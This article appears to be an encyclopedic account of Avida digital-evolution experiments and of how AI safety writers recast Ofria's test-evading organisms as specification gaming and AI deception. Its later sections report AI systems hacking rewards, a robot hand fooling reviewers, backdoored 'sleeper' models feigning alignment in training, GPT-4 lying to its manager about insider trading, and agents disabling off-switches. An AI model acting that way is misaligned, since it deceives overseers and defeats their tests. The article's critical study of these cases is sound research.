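A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that an organism reproduces at rate *w*, that its offspring carry *U* mutations on average, and that a fraction *f* of mutations are lethal. If mutations strike at random, its line of working offspring grows in proportion to

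*w* × e^(−*Uf*).

If the fast organism has *w* = 1.5 and *f* = 0.8, and the slow one has *w* = 1 and *f* = 0.4, the fast one leads by 1.01 to 0.82 at half a mutation per offspring. They are level at about one mutation per offspring. At two, the slow one leads by 0.45 to 0.30, although it copies itself more slowly.

The paper's abstract presents this result as confirming a prediction of quasi-species theory, so it did not surprise everyone. According to the theory, selection at high mutation rates favours the group of related genomes with the best average replication rate. The experiment involved no loophole, and it showed that the theory held for programs that really copy themselves and compete. Because the researchers chose the 12 pairs for their large difference in speed, the numbers do not measure how often a high mutation rate produces slow, robust organisms.

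### Mutation rates that evolved too low

In those experiments, the researchers set the mutation rate. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) used Avida to test whether selection would find the rate that lets a population adapt best if organisms could pass on their own mutation rates. Engineers who use evolution to solve problems had long hoped it would, because then they wouldn't have to choose a rate.

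Researchers first ran Avida populations at 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, with 50 runs at each rate. After about 15,000 generations, populations with a rate of about 4.6 had the highest fitness. The researchers then let the rate itself mutate, starting some populations at 10 and others at 0.001. Both groups ended far below 4.6, even though the populations that started at 10 passed through that rate on the way down.

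Populations whose mutation rates could evolve ended up far less fit than those held at the best rate. In this experiment, each of the 77 rewarded tasks doubled an organism's speed. Populations held at the best rate ended with an average fitness equivalent to about 48 doublings. Those with evolving rates reached the equivalent of 15 doublings if their rates started high and only 4 if they started low.

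Selection favored low mutation rates because most mutations with any effect do harm at once, whereas the benefit of a rare good mutation may be many generations away. Clune and colleagues showed this by pitting organisms with the best long-term mutation rate against otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The organisms that never mutated won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations, even though they could not improve.

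The researchers suspected that the shape of the fitness landscape was responsible. In a rugged landscape, an organism may have to pass through a valley of less fit genomes to reach a better one, as the lineage that lost NAND did on its way to EQU. To test this, they built a simplified version of Avida in which genomes had ten instructions of two kinds, and fitness depended only on how many there were of each. Populations evolved mutation rates close to the best rate when there was no valley or a narrow one, but far below it when the valley was wide. A lower mutation rate also lengthens the wait for a combination of mutations that crosses the valley, which gives even lower rates more time to spread.

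Lehman and colleagues later wrote that evolution had turned mutations off "entirely", which overstates the result. The evolved rates were very low, but the 2008 paper does not report that they reached zero. It concludes that engineers working on complex problems will often do better with a high fixed mutation rate than with one that evolves, although the right rate depends on the problem.

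## How AI safety writers have used the Avida story

AI safety writers learned of Ofria's experiment from the anecdote collection that Lehman and colleagues released in 2018 and published in the journal Artificial Life in 2020. Later writers mostly relied on that account or on each other's summaries of it, and they gradually came to describe a failed control in a biology study as a safety test that AI agents had cheated.

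### The 2018 collection

Elizabeth Ostrowski suggested the collection in the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University more than ten years earlier. The organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent an open call to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, and everyone who co-wrote a chosen submission became a co-author of the paper. The organisers wanted to preserve stories that researchers had passed on by word of mouth. A researcher whose experiment goes wrong in an amusing way usually fixes the problem and publishes only the final version.

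Lehman and colleagues sorted the anecdotes into four categories. Avida appears in three of them.

| Category | What it covers | Avida stories |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | Solutions that score well without doing what the experimenter wanted | Evasion of the fitness test |
| Unintended debugging | Solutions that exploit bugs in software or hardware | None |
| Exceeded expectations | Sound solutions that the experimenter had not thought of or had thought impossible | The step counter |
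| Convergence with biology | Results that resemble those of natural evolution | Genome doubling, harmful steps towards EQU, mutation rates that evolved too low |

Peter Krcah wrote a typical misspecified fitness function when he tried to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also a few tall, motionless towers whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored creatures by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold. When he watched these creatures, he saw a long pole with a heavy "head" kick its foot off the ground and topple over, swinging the lowest block into the air. Ofria also found that after he closed one gap in his test, the organisms evolved to exploit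 another.

Ofria's story fits the category less neatly than Krcah's, because Krcah used his score to choose parents, while Ofria's organisms reproduced on their own and his test only removed some of them. But both men measured a proxy for what they cared about. Ofria wanted to know how fast a mutant would replicate in the population, and he measured how fast it replicated on one set of input numbers.

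The anecdote just before Ofria's in the collection also involves a pattern that the researchers had not noticed. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks evolved to alternate between eating and not eating, regardless of what was in front of them. Randomising the order solved the problem. Ofria also randomised his test inputs, but his organisms still gained by doing badly in the test, so his problem remained.

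Lehman and colleagues connect these cases to what AI safety researchers call reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not want. They advise people who use digital evolution to distrust their own fitness functions, adopt an "adversarial mindset" when looking for loopholes, and watch what simulated solutions do as well as reading their scores. They also recommend careful supervision when evolution is applied in the real world. They write that experienced researchers get better at anticipating loopholes but still get comical results from new simulations. Lehman and colleagues therefore suggest that people who design rewards for AI use digital evolution for practice.

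### From a list of loopholes to a "treacherous turn"

Two years later, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from the AI company DeepMind, drew attention to a larger public list of about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

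The DeepMind post does not mention Avida, but an undated copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes Ofria's experiment as "Playing dumb". The entry cites the 2018 collection and a blog post from 2021, so someone probably added it after DeepMind's announcement. At least eleven other entries cite the collection.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that specification gaming often exploits an assumption the designer didn't know he was making. Ofria's mistake fits this description, since he had assumed that performance in the test environment would match performance in the population. They also concede that there is no objective way to separate gaming from welcome ingenuity, such as Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The same is true of Ofria's organisms, which might have delighted a biologist studying how prey avoid predators.

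In the blog post *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) described Ofria's experiment as a "treacherous turn". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used this term in 2014 for a danger in testing a superintelligent AI inside a restricted environment. An unfriendly AI would behave well there in order to get out, and would reveal its real aims only when people could no longer stop it. Muehlhauser wrote that some people had told him this was unrealistic, but that it had "already happened at least once before", some twenty years earlier. He had heard of the experiment from Carl Shulman, who had noticed it in a Chinese social media post.

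Muehlhauser used a weaker definition than Bostrom's. It requires a system to learn to detect when someone is testing it, hide an unwanted property during the test, and show that property at other times. Ofria's organisms met this definition while the test inputs were fixed, if "detect" only means responding differently to certain numbers. The organisms that later performed tasks only some of the time did not meet it, because they behaved the same way in the test and in the population. No Avida organism meets Bostrom's description of an AI that understands its situation and waits for the right moment, because an Avida organism just runs a short program whose behaviour depends on its inputs.

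Muehlhauser's summary of the experiment also contains a small error. He wrote that Ofria wanted to limit a digital organism's replication rate, but Ofria wanted to stop the rate from improving, whatever its level. The entry in the specification gaming list repeats this error along with most of Muehlhauser's wording. It omits Ofria's name and ends with the organisms still evading the test, although Muehlhauser quoted the full account, including the solution. It also cites the 2001 "survival of the flattest" paper as the original source and does not mention the 2004 Avida paper, which described the experiment.

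### The survey of AI deception

In the preprint *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed AI systems that they believed had learned to deceive. They discussed Ofria's organisms under the heading "Cheating the safety test" and compared them to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company had programmed to reduce emissions only during official tests. They wrote that Lehman and colleagues "trained AI agents" in an environment where an "external safety test" eliminated fast-replicating variants.

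Much of that description is wrong. The organisms evolved rather than being trained. Ofria ran the experiment years before he contributed it to the collection. His test removed mutants that were faster than their parents, even those that were slow compared with the rest of the population. The test was an experimental control and had nothing to do with safety.

*AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, a 2023 article in The Conversation by the same writers as the survey, repeated the safety-test version for general readers. It usefully qualified the story by saying that the agents played dead because of "a goal to survive, rather than a goal to deceive". But the organisms had no goal of survival either, only code that selection had favoured.

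Park and colleagues corrected much of this in a revised version of the survey, published in the journal Patterns in May 2024. They named Ofria, explained his interest in high mutation rates, and described both evasions and the eventual solution. But they kept the heading and still presented the experiment as a case of AI systems tricking tests "designed to evaluate their safety". Later in the paper, they wrote that the experimenter had intended the agents to learn to reproduce slowly, which was never his aim.

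| Retelling | Purpose given for the test | Evasions described | Solution included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, 2021 | To limit replication rates | Both | Only in a quotation |
| *Specification Gaming Examples* | To limit replication rates | Both | No |
| Park and colleagues, 2023 | A safety test | Playing dead | No |
| The Conversation, 2023 | A safety test | Playing dead | No |
| Park and colleagues, 2024 | To study evolution at high mutation rates, but under the heading of a safety test | Both | Yes |

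All five retellings describe the organisms as "playing dead", although the 2004 paper reported only that they performed worse in the test. Leaving out the solution also changes the lesson. A reader could conclude that Ofria never managed to stop the organisms, but he did so by measuring them in the population.

The phrase "safety test" is more misleading than these omissions. It suggests that Ofria considered fast replication dangerous and that he missed a dangerous system. Selection in Avida ordinarily favours fast replication, and the only risk was to his experiment.

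### Whether the comparison holds

The best argument for the comparison does not depend on these details. If people repeatedly discard whatever scores badly on a test, they keep the cases that the test wrongly passes. Suppose that 1,000 mutants have a real advantage, and that 999 of them show it in the test and are discarded. The only improved mutant left is the one whose advantage the test missed. A more accurate test would miss fewer mutants, but any improved mutants that remained would still be ones it had missed. Park and colleagues make the same general point, writing that evolutionary pressures "can select for agents that deceive their selection mechanism".

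AI developers also train systems, test them, and change or discard the ones that fail, so their tests could act as a similar filter. But in Avida, the hidden trait was faster replication, so organisms that passed the test with it automatically had an advantage in the population. An AI model's hidden fault gives it no such advantage unless something else in its training favours that fault, such as a reward that is easier to earn by cheating. Ofria's experiment cannot show whether that happens, because it depends on how developers train the model.

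A second difficulty is that Avida's organisms change by random mutation, whereas developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers to improve its score. Trained systems can still exploit a blind spot. Park and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers approved. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. The reviewers' approval reinforced this behavior, although the system did not need to detect that anyone was watching.

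However, some learning methods may be more prone to this than others. In 2022 Brian Muhia commented on Muehlhauser's post, quoting work by DeepMind researchers who had compared several methods in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to behave well in a simulation before it could act in reality. Black-box optimisers, which like evolution judge a whole strategy by its results, behaved in a way that resembled a treacherous turn. In their analysis, the researchers also found that black-box optimisation favoured hiding the agent's strategy and disabling its off-switch. Q-learning, which estimates the value of individual actions, favoured neither. If this pattern holds more widely, Avida is a poor guide to systems that learn by other methods. But results from such simple worlds may not carry over to large language models.

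Another objection is that "deception" implies intent. Park and colleagues avoid this by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they say explicitly that a system need not have beliefs or goals. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey by a different team, bases its definition on research into animal signals, which also allows for deception without intent. A harmless insect that looks like a wasp misleads birds without intending to. On definitions like these, Ofria's organisms were deceptive, since he believed for a time that he had blocked their improvements. But the word is then too broad to support conclusions about AI systems that plan. Park and colleagues also warn about systems that might strategically deceive their developers, and the organisms are not evidence of that ability.

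The story also doesn't show how often such surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues called their selection a "greatest hits" collection, yet they concluded that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". The ninety submissions show that many researchers have a surprise to report, but not how many uneventful experiments they ran for each one. On the other hand, researchers often leave such surprises out of their papers. Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would be a better basis for an estimate.

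### Evidence from language models

Experiments on language models test some of these ideas more directly. In the 2024 version of their survey, Park and colleagues describe a study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Some models first wrote out their reasoning on a "secret scratchpad". In one example, dated 2023, the model wrote that it was still in training and had to pretend to share a harmless goal. Standard safety training failed to remove the harmful behaviour, especially in large models that had learned to reason this way. The behaviour persisted even when the models no longer wrote out their reasoning.

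The year in the prompt worked much like the fixed numbers in Ofria's test. Anyone who tested these models only with prompts dated 2023 would have seen secure code, just as Ofria saw organisms that seemed no fitter than their parents. In Avida, however, the behaviour evolved without anyone planning it, because the test removed fitter organisms that lacked it. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained it into their models to see whether safety training would remove it. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that such behaviour can persist, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce it.

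A model can also do worse in response to a cue even when it gains nothing by doing so. In a 2023 preprint, Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Perez and colleagues using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The models answered less accurately when a profile described the user as "very uneducated" rather than "very educated". Park and colleagues attribute this to imitation, because badly written questions may tend to get worse answers in the text models learn from. If so, a drop in performance on certain inputs does not by itself show that a model is hiding an ability or that a test selected for the drop.

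Language models can also work out a deception for themselves. Scheurer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company and pressured it to do well. It traded on inside information, reasoned privately that it should avoid admitting this, and told its manager that it had relied on public information. Park and colleagues caution that such behaviour might imitate human strategies in the training text. Even so, GPT-4 produced the lie within a single exchange, whereas in Avida a new way past the test had to arise by mutation and then spread over many generations.

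To deceive a safety test in this way, a model would also need some evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. Park and colleagues noted that the language models of the time could, in some settings, correctly answer questions about their own training, and they thought future models might learn to recognise evaluations. A model that understood what tests are like might recognise one it had never seen, whereas Ofria's organisms could respond only to numbers that stayed the same for generations.

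According to *AI Deception*, systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger them to. Ofria's original test supplied both an incentive and a trigger, but the organisms kept evading it after he randomised the inputs, which left them no trigger to recognise.
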